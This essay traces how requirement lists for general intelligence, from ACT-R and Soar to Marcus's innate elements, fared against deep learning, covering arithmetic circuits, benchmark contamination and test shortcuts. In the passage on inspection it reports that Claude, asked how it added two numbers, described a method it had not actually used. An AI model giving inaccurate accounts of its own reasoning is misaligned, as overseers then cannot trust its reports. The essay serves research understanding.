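# How lists of capacities thought necessary for general intelligence fared against deep learning

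## What did the lists claim, and how can the claims be scored?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence means the ability to deal with the full range of problems that people deal with, rather than a single task such as playing chess. From the 1980s on, researchers in AI and cognitive science published lists of what a machine would need to have it. The lists typically included symbols, common sense, causal models, planning, several kinds of memory and lifelong learning, and many of the researchers thought engineers would have to design these things explicitly. Neural networks, which came to dominate AI in the 2010s and 2020s, instead learn most of their abilities from data. Scoring the lists against the networks' record is complicated because one item often contains several claims, and because a system can pass a test without having the capacity the test was meant to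 measure.

### One sum, four kinds of system

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them with explicit rules. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) traces it to the view that step-by-step reasoning is the essence of intelligence, and notes that people design both the symbolic expressions and the rules of inference. In a symbolic program for 36 + 59, a programmer specifies every step, perhaps using a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. The program looks up 6 + 9, writes 5 and carries 1, then looks up 3 + 5, adds the carried 1 and writes 9.

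A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, processes and learning mechanisms meant to support all of a mind's tasks. Two prominent examples are ACT-R, which researchers use mainly to model human behaviour, and Soar, whose developers mainly aim to build capable AI agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the layout they share. Working memory holds the current situation and goals, procedural memory holds skills as if-then rules, and declarative memory holds facts and experiences. In each cycle, the system selects and carries out an action whose conditions match working memory. The action may fetch a fact, start a movement or set the conditions for the next action. Learning can add facts and rules, as when Soar writes new rules into its procedural memory (*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, 2023), but it cannot change the layout.

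For arithmetic, the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* stores the fact that 3 + 4 = 7 as a small record with slots for the two addends and the sum. When the goal is to add two digits in a column and memory supplies their sum, an if-then rule sets the subgoal of writing that sum down. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) gives the further rules that step through the columns from the right. With these rules, ACT-R would add 36 and 59 much as a schoolchild does. People wrote the arithmetic facts and rules, but the memories and the cycle are the same as in any other ACT-R model.

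A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and nobody writes rules for the task. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small network to do binary addition and multiplication by predicting the next symbol. They chose binary sums because similar inputs can have very different answers, so blending nearby examples does not work. The network still solved sums outside its training set. Their experiments suggested that it converts the symbols into internal values, computes on those values and converts the result back into symbols.

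Large language models are neural networks with billions of weights, or parameters, that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in vast amounts of text. Most are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer scores how well that position matches each of the others it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and mixes in information from the other positions in those proportions. Scaling means training similar networks with more parameters, data and computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, although it was trained only to predict the next word in internet text.

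*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, offered an explanation. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so at first memorising takes less space. But internet text contains far too many sums to store, so with enough data and training the network should learn the procedure instead. This was an argument about what training should favour, and researchers later looked inside such networks to see what it had produced.

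### Capacity, component and design

Someone who puts "planning" on a list of requirements for general intelligence could be making any of three claims. The capacity claim is that general intelligence needs the ability to plan. The component claim is that it needs a distinct part that does the planning. The design claim is that people must build that part, because general learning will not produce it. The design claim implies the other two, but both could still be true if it were refuted.

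Researchers differed in how much they claimed. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a well-known list from cognitive science, claimed only that its "core ingredients" play an active part in human-like learning and thought, and that the machine learning of the day had yet to capture them. It took no position on where the ingredients come from, and stated outright that they need not be innate or built in. Some designed architectures also lack a separate component for each capacity. In Laird's account of ACT-R and Soar, complex cognition comes from long sequences of the basic cycle, with no additional module for planning, language or reflection on one's own thinking.

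Arithmetic shows that a design claim can be false even if the matching capacity claim is true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that nobody had equipped with a method for addition. When the model computes 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. This finding refutes the design claim for simple addition, but it is compatible with the capacity claim that general intelligence requires the ability to add.

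The component claim is harder to judge because it depends on what "component" means. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched for the machinery of arithmetic in four language models that had no special training in it. In Meta's Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on simple sums. A few parts of the circuit copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, some 1.5% of the layer, are enough to produce the answer. Each neuron responds to a crude pattern. One, for example, makes every answer between 150 and 180 more likely when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. For 226 − 68, the combined effect of many such neurons is to select 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", neither a general algorithm nor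 a memorised table. The prediction in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is therefore about half right, since training produced a part of the network that does arithmetic but not a self-contained module with a general procedure.

The claim that nobody designed this is about parts made for particular capacities, and people do contribute much else to a language model. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the types of layer, the training task and the way tokens represent words, and only one from the machine, the adjustment of parameters. The list is a useful corrective to talk of networks that learn everything by themselves, but none of the seventeen is an adder, so it does not contradict the claim. The distinction is not always clear. Meta's developers, for example, gave Llama 3.1-8B a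 single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, which probably makes short sums easier.

### The four verdicts

A capacity on a requirement list can have met one of four fates, and each verdict needs its own kind of evidence.

| Verdict | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arose in general training | The capacity appeared in a network that learned from broad data with a general objective, such as predicting text | Success on unfamiliar problems, and a training record with nothing aimed at the capacity |
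| Arose with targeted training | The capacity appeared, or became reliable, after training aimed at it, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning problems | A comparison of the same network before and after, and success beyond the practice problems |
| Supplied from outside by tools or scaffold | Ordinary software around the network provides the capacity, as when a language model passes a sum to a calculator | Tests with the software switched on and off |
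| Still weak | The best current systems fail or are unreliable | Failures that persist when testers change the wording, the format and the instructions |

GPT-3's arithmetic is an example of general training, and Maltoni and Ferrara's small network is an example of targeted training. Both count against the design claim because each network found its own method. Targeted training still gives the lists some support, though, since somebody had to pick out the capacity as important and prepare exercises for it. A calculator gives them more support, since people designed its arithmetic component from start to finish.

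General and targeted training are hard to tell apart from outside. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 models that had nominally received only general training on two popular benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on world knowledge, and GSM8K has mathematical word problems. For the same amount of computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When every model was given the same extra practice on similar questions, the gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

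The most likely explanation is that the newer models had already had such practice. Some developers had begun to mix question-and-answer material into general training, and others chose their training text according to how it affected benchmark scores. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stress, none of this is cheating. But what a developer describes as "general training" may include a good deal of targeted practice, so the verdict is most reliable for older models or those with open training records. Such practice also complicates the dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly with scale.

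A low score doesn't by itself justify the verdict "still weak", because it can have causes other than a missing capacity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses a contest to predict events in young people's lives in which every model did badly. Some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable in principle. To conclude that, they would first have to rule out that the sample was too small or that relevant facts had not been recorded. Similarly, an awkward prompt can make a language model fail a planning test even if it is able to plan.

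### Leaked tests

If a benchmark's problems are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect only recall. This problem, called contamination, is common. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of Meta's Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, and another study that found levels of up to 91.8% on popular multilingual benchmarks. Writing new tests helps only for a while, because people soon copy them into code repositories, forums and other datasets, and the copies end up in the next round of training data.

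*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence that models had trained on test problems. It gave four openly released models a few solved examples and a question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some wrote out further problems from the same test with the official solutions, none of which had been in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in one case including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

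The researchers then recalculated the scores over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked problem as a failure. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. These new scores can be too low, because a model could have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. They can also be too high, because the researchers counted only complete matches as leaks and so missed paraphrases.

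Another remedy is to alter the problems. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Both models kept most of their score, so most of the skill carried over to tasks they had not seen in that form. Familiarity with the originals contributed at most the difference between the two scores, unless the changes also made some tasks easier.

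### Shortcuts

Even a secret test can measure the wrong thing. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, uses pairs of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". The reader must decide who "they" are. The test's designers thought that statistics about words would not be enough to do this. Roitblat objects that "feared" may occur more often near "councilmen", and "advocated" near "demonstrators", in which case a system could choose correctly without understanding why councils refuse permits. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' broader worry that competition over a fixed test leads researchers to build models that exploit accidental patterns in its data.

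The format of a test can also distort its scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC, a set of grade-school questions. In the usual format, a model rates each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and newer models did no better than older ones for the same amount of computation. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU, newer models did much better than older ones. The questions were the same, so the second format partly measured practice with multiple choice.

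Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which presents a testing environment for AI agents based on these psychologists' experiments, describes how they handle it. Before crediting an animal with a capacity, they consider its history, earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus, and rule out other ways it could have succeeded. A battery of different tests is a partial safeguard, because a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on all.

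### From success to method

Roitblat's main argument, which goes further than leaks and shortcuts, is that passing a test does not prove a system has common sense, even if a system with common sense would pass. To infer otherwise is to commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Passing, he writes, does not reveal whether the test taker "knew the answers or just knew the answer key". He applies this to ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles (unrelated to the grade-school ARC) in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. A developer could generate huge numbers of possible grids, pay people to label the rule behind each one, and train a model on the labels. The model would then score well, but the labellers would have done the reasoning.

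This is logically correct, but the scenario only shows what could happen and is no evidence that any developer did it. Freiesleben and Zezulka make the point more constructively. They write the inference from scores as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F supports a conclusion I only together with assumptions A. Even to conclude that a model would do equally well on further problems of the same kind, one must assume that the test data are independent of the model, that the problems are independent draws from a single distribution, and that there are enough of them. To conclude something about common sense, one must also assume that the problems represent common sense properly and that other reasonable tests of it would give similar results. Leaked tests violate the assumption that the data are independent of the model, and shortcuts undermine the assumption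 that the problems represent common sense properly. Researchers can check such assumptions, so the inference need not be a fallacy.

How much a system's method matters depends on the claim. A capacity is something a system can do, by any mechanism, so success that holds up on new and altered problems is good evidence for it. Roitblat would not accept such evidence for intelligence itself, which he thinks is not a matter of behaviour. He has a stronger case on the component claim, because a network's internal organisation cannot be inferred from its scores.

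Asking a model how it reached an answer does not help. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude explain how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they had observed it doing something else. They rely instead on intervention, changing something inside the network and watching the output. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento", so the model had been using the state as an intermediate step.

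Inspection has limits too. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, may introduce artefacts, and takes hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. Different teams can also reach different conclusions about the same network. Nikankin and colleagues had found a bag of heuristics in several models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a much more orderly method in those two. In their account, the network represents each number by its size and its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and it adds by rotation. On the circle for 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That puts the sum at the position of 5, the last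 digit of 15.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested their account by replacing GPT-J's internal activity with their fitted curve, which preserved most of that activity's effect on the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found another pattern, separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and noted that a unified explanation was still missing. The teams disagree about how the networks add, but they all describe machinery that came out of training, which is what matters for the design claim.

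## What did cognitive-architecture researchers say a general mind must have?

The builders of cognitive architectures had a practical reason to list requirements, because they had to decide what to fix in the design and what a system could acquire later. Architectures differ in how much they build in. Langley, Laird and Rogers, in *Cognitive Architectures*, compare this to the way some houses have built-in closets and others leave storage to movable furniture.

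### How Soar and ACT-R choose and learn

Soar and ACT-R, whose developers wrote most of the lists, choose the next step in different ways. When several if-then rules fit the situation, ACT-R calculates the utility of each as U = PG − C, where G is the value of the current goal, P is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to it, and C is the expected time. If the goal is worth 20, a rule that succeeds nine times in ten and takes 2 units of time has a utility of 16, while a faster rule that succeeds six times in ten and takes 1 unit has a utility of 11. ACT-R adds random noise before it picks the highest value, so it occasionally tries a rule with lower utility, and it revises P and C as results come in.

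When Soar's knowledge does not determine the next step, the system reaches an impasse. It then sets a new goal of resolving the impasse and works on it with the same basic cycle it uses for other goals. Suppose it has to add 6 and 9 and no rule supplies the answer. It might count up from 9 until it reaches 15. Soar then stores a new rule linking the relevant conditions to the result, which its developers call chunking, so that next time it gets 15 directly.

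Soar agents served as pilots in an Air Force simulation with 5,000 agents, some of them human, and ACT-R models matched human reaction times and error rates in many experiments. Langley and colleagues left neural networks out of their comparison of architectures because they knew of none with similar breadth. They did note that some architectures used neural networks as components.

### The Newell Test

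Allen Newell, who designed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, complained that cognitive scientists were too absorbed in narrow questions. Psychologists had proposed various limits on short-term memory, for example, but had not shown that a person with those limits could function intelligently. Newell published 13 criteria for a theory of the human mind in 1980 and a slightly different 13 in 1990, and spent less than two pages on them each time. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, the developers of ACT-R, condensed the two lists into twelve criteria, suggested how to grade each one, and called the result the Newell Test. They applied it to ACT-R and to "classical connectionism", their term for networks of simple units that learn through local adjustments to their weights.

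| Criterion | Question for grading | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flexible behaviour | Can it in principle compute anything, though with errors? | Mixed | Better |
| 2. Real-time operation | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| 3. Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| 4. Vast knowledge | How does performance change as the knowledge base grows? | Worse | Mixed |
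| 5. Robustness to error and surprise | Can its agents cope in changing environments? | Mixed | Better |
| 6. Integration of diverse knowledge | Can it produce everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| 7. Natural language | Could it take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| 8. Self-awareness | Can it explain the function of phenomena that reflect consciousness? | Worse | Worse |
| 9. Learning | Does it cover the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
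| 10. Development | Can it account for how abilities unfold in children? | Better | Worse |
| 11. Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
| 12. Realisation in the brain | Do its parts map onto brain processes? | Best | Worse |

Anderson and Lebiere graded each theory's results only against its own other results, giving each theory one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". They did not think they could credibly judge a comparison that included their own theory, and they wanted the grades to show where each theory needed work. Connectionism's "worse" on using vast knowledge and on integrating it therefore means that it did less well on those criteria than on language, learning or development.

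Anderson and Lebiere based these two grades on small networks. On knowledge, they cited catastrophic interference, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it learned before. This makes it hard to learn things one after another, but it doesn't clearly limit how much a network can hold when it trains on everything together, as language models later did. On integration, they found few connectionist models of inference or analogy, and a well-known model of analogy had gone beyond classical connectionist methods to bind variables.

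ACT-R also had gaps. Its demonstrations of analogy and metaphor were small, and nobody had run it with a knowledge base as large as a person's. The largest attempt loaded a database of English words into more than 400,000 records, but it had not yet been analyzed. Connectionism did comparatively well on language, but Anderson and Lebiere thought its models were far from able to take the SAT, the American college admission test.

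Some of the criteria set a strange standard for artificial systems. Newell used "flexible behaviour" to mean computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation in principle, which almost every programming language has. The psychologist Richard Young objected that this is an all-or-nothing test, and proposed that the same tasks should be easy or hard for an architecture as for people. Anderson and Lebiere accepted this as an improvement. The criteria on development, evolution and the brain constrain a theory of human beings, and an artificial mind could fail all three and still be general.

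### Symbols as a mechanism and as a function

Newell's sixth criterion originally required the use of "symbols and abstractions". He used "symbol" to mean something inside a system that gives access to knowledge stored elsewhere in it. He argued that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of knowledge, and that a mind has so much that it must spread it out. The mind therefore needs a way to bring each piece to where it will be processed, which symbols provide.

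Anderson and Lebiere thought Newell had confused a mechanism with a function. He had shown that a mind must bring together knowledge from different places, and symbols are one proposed way to do so. They renamed the criterion "integrate diverse knowledge" and suggested grading theories on whether one system could produce everyday inference, induction, metaphor and analogy without special preparation for any of them. The criterion now required a capacity rather than a component, so a theory could pass without symbols, although Anderson and Lebiere still expected the mechanism to involve symbols more or less as Newell intended.

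ACT-RN, a version of ACT-R that they had built from neural networks and described in 1993, illustrates the difference. To add 2 and 3, it opens connections that copy both digits from the network holding the current goal to a network that stores addition facts. That network settles on 5, and other connections carry the 5 back. A symbolic program would use variables here, as in x + y = z, but ACT-RN has no explicit variables and gets the same effect by copying. Because people designed the wiring, the system is no evidence of what networks can learn by themselves, but it does show that a system can have the capacity without the usual component.

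James McClelland, David Plaut and two colleagues replied for the connectionists in the same journal issue. Anderson and Lebiere had blamed the weaknesses of connectionism on its failure to acknowledge a symbolic level of thought. McClelland's group answered that they did acknowledge such a level as an approximation, and objected only to formulating the basic principles of processing and learning there. In their view, symbolic thought emerges from many simple units acting together and does not always behave as exact rules would predict.

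Their main example was the English past tense. An ACT-R model by Niels Taatgen and Anderson either applies the general "-ed" rule or recalls an exception. But 59% of the exceptions end in a "d" or "t" sound, as most regular past tenses do. In a connectionist network, the connections that turn "like" into "liked" also help add the "t" in "kept". The ACT-R model applies one rule at a time, so it can't benefit from this partial regularity. Anderson and Lebiere conceded that their model's treatment of sound was too crude, but believed that an extended version could account for the pattern.

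The two groups also disagreed about strategy. McClelland's group preferred to study a few areas closely, and worried that aiming for Newell's breadth would distract researchers from informative failures. Anderson and Lebiere bet that models built with so little concern for integration would never fit together into a whole mind. They assumed there would be separate models to join, but a language model is a single network that learns from text on all kinds of subjects.

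Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord rejected both approaches. They argued that ordinary computation could never satisfy the criteria, and pointed out that after decades of work no computer could converse as well as a toddler. Language models have since overturned that evidence, but not their separate argument from conscious experience.

### Potentially hundreds of parts

The most elaborate list came from *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004), a study done at the Institute for Defense Analyses for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted a machine that could learn and reason at the level of a five-year-old, though without the child's experience. Rolfe and Haugh assumed that a human-level thinking machine must consist of "potentially hundreds" of distinct subsystems that differ in their structure, their ways of reasoning and learning, and their forms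 of knowledge. They arranged the ingredients along six axes, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Axis | Ingredients |
|---|---|
| Levels of mind | Instinct, learned reaction, deliberation, reflection, self-reflection, self-consciousness |
| Unification (how the parts combine to produce behaviour) | Reaction, planning, pursuit of goals, understanding, creativity, consciousness |
| Learning strategies | Rote, stimulus and response, learning from mistakes, instruction, discourse, exploration and discovery |
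| Reasoning domains | Time, space, causality, resources, common sense, preferences, purposes and taboos |
| Reasoning mechanisms | Deduction, reasoning with exceptions, probability, induction, inference to an explanation, analogy |
| Knowledge | General facts, remembered episodes, concepts, components (linked sets of facts and concepts), relations, stories, lessons |

The levels of mind come from a draft book by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who illustrated them with a woman named Joan crossing a road. She turns her head at a sound by instinct, reacts to a speeding car as she has learned to, and deliberates about what to say at a meeting. The three highest levels cover her thoughts afterwards, when she reflects on her decision to run across, concludes that she should not have neglected her injured knee, and wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

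Rolfe and Haugh then sketched an architecture to cover every ingredient and described 61 functional packages for it in seven groups, including ones for reasoning, particular domains and conversation. This move from capacities to components depends on their opening premise, which they present as a view that many cognitive scientists share, not as a finding. They offered the framework only as a starting point for discussion.

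Push Singh of MIT, whom they cite, justified designing so much by arguing that a powerful learning machine depends on a powerful architecture. To improve itself quickly, a machine must be good at guessing which changes will help, and there may be no general way to do this without the full intelligence of the finished system. The scaling argument is nearly the opposite, that a simple learning method with enough data will find the structure it needs.

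The study also assessed more than fifteen existing systems on the six axes, using their developers' own accounts. Even by these accounts, coverage was limited. Soar, ACT-R and other working systems needed a lot of low-level programming to add any ingredient their designs lacked. Learning mostly refined the knowledge that people had put in at the start. The established systems clustered at the easy end of the axes. Newer ones reached further on some axes, but their developers had not yet implemented all of the abilities in question. Most systems were also weak at self-reflection and at sharing knowledge, which would make them hard to combine.

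The survey included DARWIN, a series of brain-inspired neural models with over 50,000 cells and 600,000 connections, which counted as large at the time. GPT-3 had nearly 300,000 times as many weights as DARWIN had connections. A survey of systems that small could give little idea of what much larger networks would do.

### Twelve requirements

Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, derived their list from the conditions in which an intelligent agent has to act. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They set out eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents. The environment is complex and changing, for example, tasks can be new, other agents affect the outcome, and the agent has limited computing power. From these they derived twelve requirements for an architecture:

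- R0: one fixed structure for all tasks
- R1: a symbol system
- R2: the ability to represent and use knowledge specific to one modality, such as vision
- R3: the same for large and diverse bodies of knowledge
- R4: the same for knowledge of differing generality
- R5: the same for diverse levels of knowledge
- R6: the same for beliefs that do not depend on current perception, such as a belief about what is in the next room
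- R7: the same for rich, hierarchical knowledge about how to control behaviour
- R8: the same for metacognitive knowledge, which is knowledge about one's own knowledge and thinking
- R9: deliberation that can be either bounded or unbounded
- R10: diverse and comprehensive learning
- R11: incremental learning during operation

Laird and Wray described these requirements as "hypothesized as necessary" for human-level intelligence, and assumed that the list was not yet sufficient. They also warned that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing those it already meets. This is a good reason to plan the whole system together rather than assemble a mind from separately built parts, but it leaves open whether people or training should do the integrating.

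### A roadmap with tests

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted the twelve requirements as a provisional starting point but changed R0 from a requirement about how a system is built to one about what it can do. They replaced the fixed structure with a requirement that the agent take on new tasks without anyone having to reprogram it. They wanted to allow for systems whose structure changes dramatically as they develop, as long as the agent makes the changes itself.

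They added 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, physical action, reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and dealing with quantities. They declined to put these in order, because research groups disagreed about where to begin. Deep-learning researchers, for example, often assumed that perception and movement should come before language. GPT-3, which learned from text alone, did not follow that order.

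The roadmap also has seven scenarios for testing progress:

- **Video games:** The system must learn a wide range of games that its developers have not seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller.
- **Preschool:** A robot or virtual agent does the varied activities of a young child, such as building with blocks.
- **Reading:** The system works through a school reading curriculum and takes the usual tests.
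- **Stories and scenes:** It watches a film or hears a story and retells it in another form.
- **School:** A virtual student attends a real high-school class and learns from the textbook.
- **Coffee:** A robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. The idea comes from a doubt that Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, expressed about robots.
- **Employment:** The system can learn most of the jobs that people do for pay, a goal that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005.

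Some tasks within the scenarios are very specific. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The system must say where Sam will think the ball is. Adams and colleagues knew that developers could complete a long list of such tasks by writing a separate program for each and adding a switch to choose among them. They therefore preferred broad families of tasks, and included many that require learning and generalisation.

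They suggested that doing well in half of the competence areas, across several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and that a system that did well in 90% would be almost there. These thresholds are hard to justify because they treat all the areas as equally important and whatever is missing as minor. The researchers also thought that neither their own competence areas nor the twelve requirements were likely to be necessary or sufficient, a weaker position than Laird and Wray's.

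### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom tried to state what cognitive-architecture researchers had come to agree on. They drew mainly on three architectures: Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's Sigma. They called the result a standard model of the mind, and it later became known as the Common Model of Cognition. It describes human-like minds, whether natural or artificial, and has five main components: perception, motor control, working memory, declarative long-term memory and procedural long-term memory.

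The components work in parallel, but action selection is a bottleneck because procedural memory selects only one action in each cycle. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in people. Memories contain symbols and numerical information, such as how recently or how often the system has used an item. The system learns incrementally, as a by-product of normal operation.

Like Soar and ACT-R, the model has no separate modules for planning or language. It leaves several matters open for lack of agreement, including emotion, mental imagery, metacognition and whether memory for episodes is distinct from memory for facts. Laird and Lebiere had both supplied assessments for the 2004 study, but that study's design has 61 functional packages, while the model has five components. Agreeing that a mind must be able to plan did not lead researchers to agree that it needs a separate module for planning.

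### What the lists have in common

The table shows which items appear on each list. For Adams and colleagues, it includes the areas of competence and their subdivisions but not the requirements they adopted from Laird and Wray.

| Item | Newell Test | Rolfe and Haugh | Laird and Wray | Adams and colleagues | Common Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting store of knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
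| Knowledge of oneself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planning or deliberation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language or communication | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Symbols | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perception and movement | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Causal reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Common sense | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emotion or motivation | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |

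Only learning and a lasting store of knowledge are on all five lists. An omission does not always mean that researchers thought an ability unimportant. The Common Model leaves out planning because its authors expected planning to come from the basic cycle. Many researchers would count common sense as part of having and using vast knowledge.

The lists also contain different kinds of item. The first nine criteria of the Newell Test are capacities in Anderson and Lebiere's version, which rewords the one on symbols. Most of the 14 areas listed by Adams and colleagues are capacities too. The Common Model mainly lists components. In Laird and Wray's list, R9 to R11 are capacities, while R0 and R1 concern how a system is organised. R2 to R8 combine a capacity with a condition on the system's internals. The agent must represent a kind of knowledge as well as use it effectively, and behavioural tests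 can check only the use.

Apart from Singh's comment, these researchers offered little argument for the design claim. Their job was to design architectures, and most assumed that people would specify the memories and the basic cycle. Adams and colleagues allowed learning a larger role. They endorsed Nilsson's aim of a system that people could teach to do thousands of jobs, and they wanted their map to be useful to both deep-learning researchers and those who worked with logic.

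## What did critics of neural networks say had to be built in?

Unlike most builders of cognitive architectures, some critics of neural networks argued for the design claim at length. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks without symbols could not explain how the mind composes thoughts from parts. By the mid-2010s, networks could recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and beat professional Go players, so critics had to say more exactly what was missing. Two of their lists became well known, one by the psychologist Gary Marcus and one by Brenden Lake and three colleagues. The lists include many of the same things, but Marcus wanted engineers to build them in, while Lake's group left open where they should come from.

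### Marcus's formula

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed a claim by the company DeepMind that its Go program had started from a blank slate. To make such claims comparable, he wrote:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. "Innate" means not learned, so in a machine it covers whatever the designers put in. In a symbolic program for 36 + 59, the procedure for carrying belongs to *a*, the layout of digits in columns to *r* and the table of single-digit sums to *k*, while *e* is empty. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and its *a* would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights.

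Nobody can calculate anything with this formula, but it shows that the dispute is about how much must be built in. David Wolpert's "No Free Lunch" theorem of 1996 implies that *a* cannot be zero, because every learning algorithm favours some generalisations over others and none is best for all problems. Stuart Geman and colleagues had shown in 1992 that *r* cannot be zero either. Marcus also counts the number of layers, the learning rule and the meaning of each input unit as innate machinery. By that standard every neural network has some, but he complained that very little of it reflected ideas about how minds work.

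### Ten candidate elements

On 5 October 2017 Marcus debated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at New York University (NYU) and Facebook. The announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, presented LeCun as an advocate of general learning mechanisms. Marcus, by contrast, thought that deep-learning systems would remain limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains. At the debate he proposed ten elements:

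| Element | What it means |
|---|---|
| Representations of objects | Treating a cup as one thing, not as patches of colour |
| Structured, algebraic representations | Expressions whose parts have definite roles, like the phrases in a sentence |
| Operations over variables | Procedures that work for any value, such as adding 2 to *x* |
| A type-token distinction | Telling a kind from an individual, as with "dog" and "my dog" |
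| A capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals | Keeping track of what there is, where it is and how it moves |
| A way of representing the affordances of objects | Knowing what an object can be used for, such as a chair for sitting |
| Spatiotemporal contiguity | Expecting things to be continuous in space and time |
| Causality | Knowing that some events bring about others |
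| Translational invariance | Recognising a pattern wherever it appears in an image |
| Capacity for cost-benefit analysis | Weighing what an action would gain against what it would cost |

The list combines elements of computation from Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) with concepts from the work of Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist who studies infants. Most of its items concern representation, the *r* in his formula.

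Marcus had several reasons for wanting such things built in. Newborns, for example, can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, although little of the relevant information is likely to reach them in the womb. Findings like this are good evidence about people, but do not show that a machine needs the same start. He also mentioned young ibex, which live on cliffs, where learning by falling could kill them. Such danger is a reason to build in even what an animal could learn. Spelke went further, finding it hard to see how association alone could produce ideas as abstract as those of an object, a set or a place. If it cannot, something else has to supply them.

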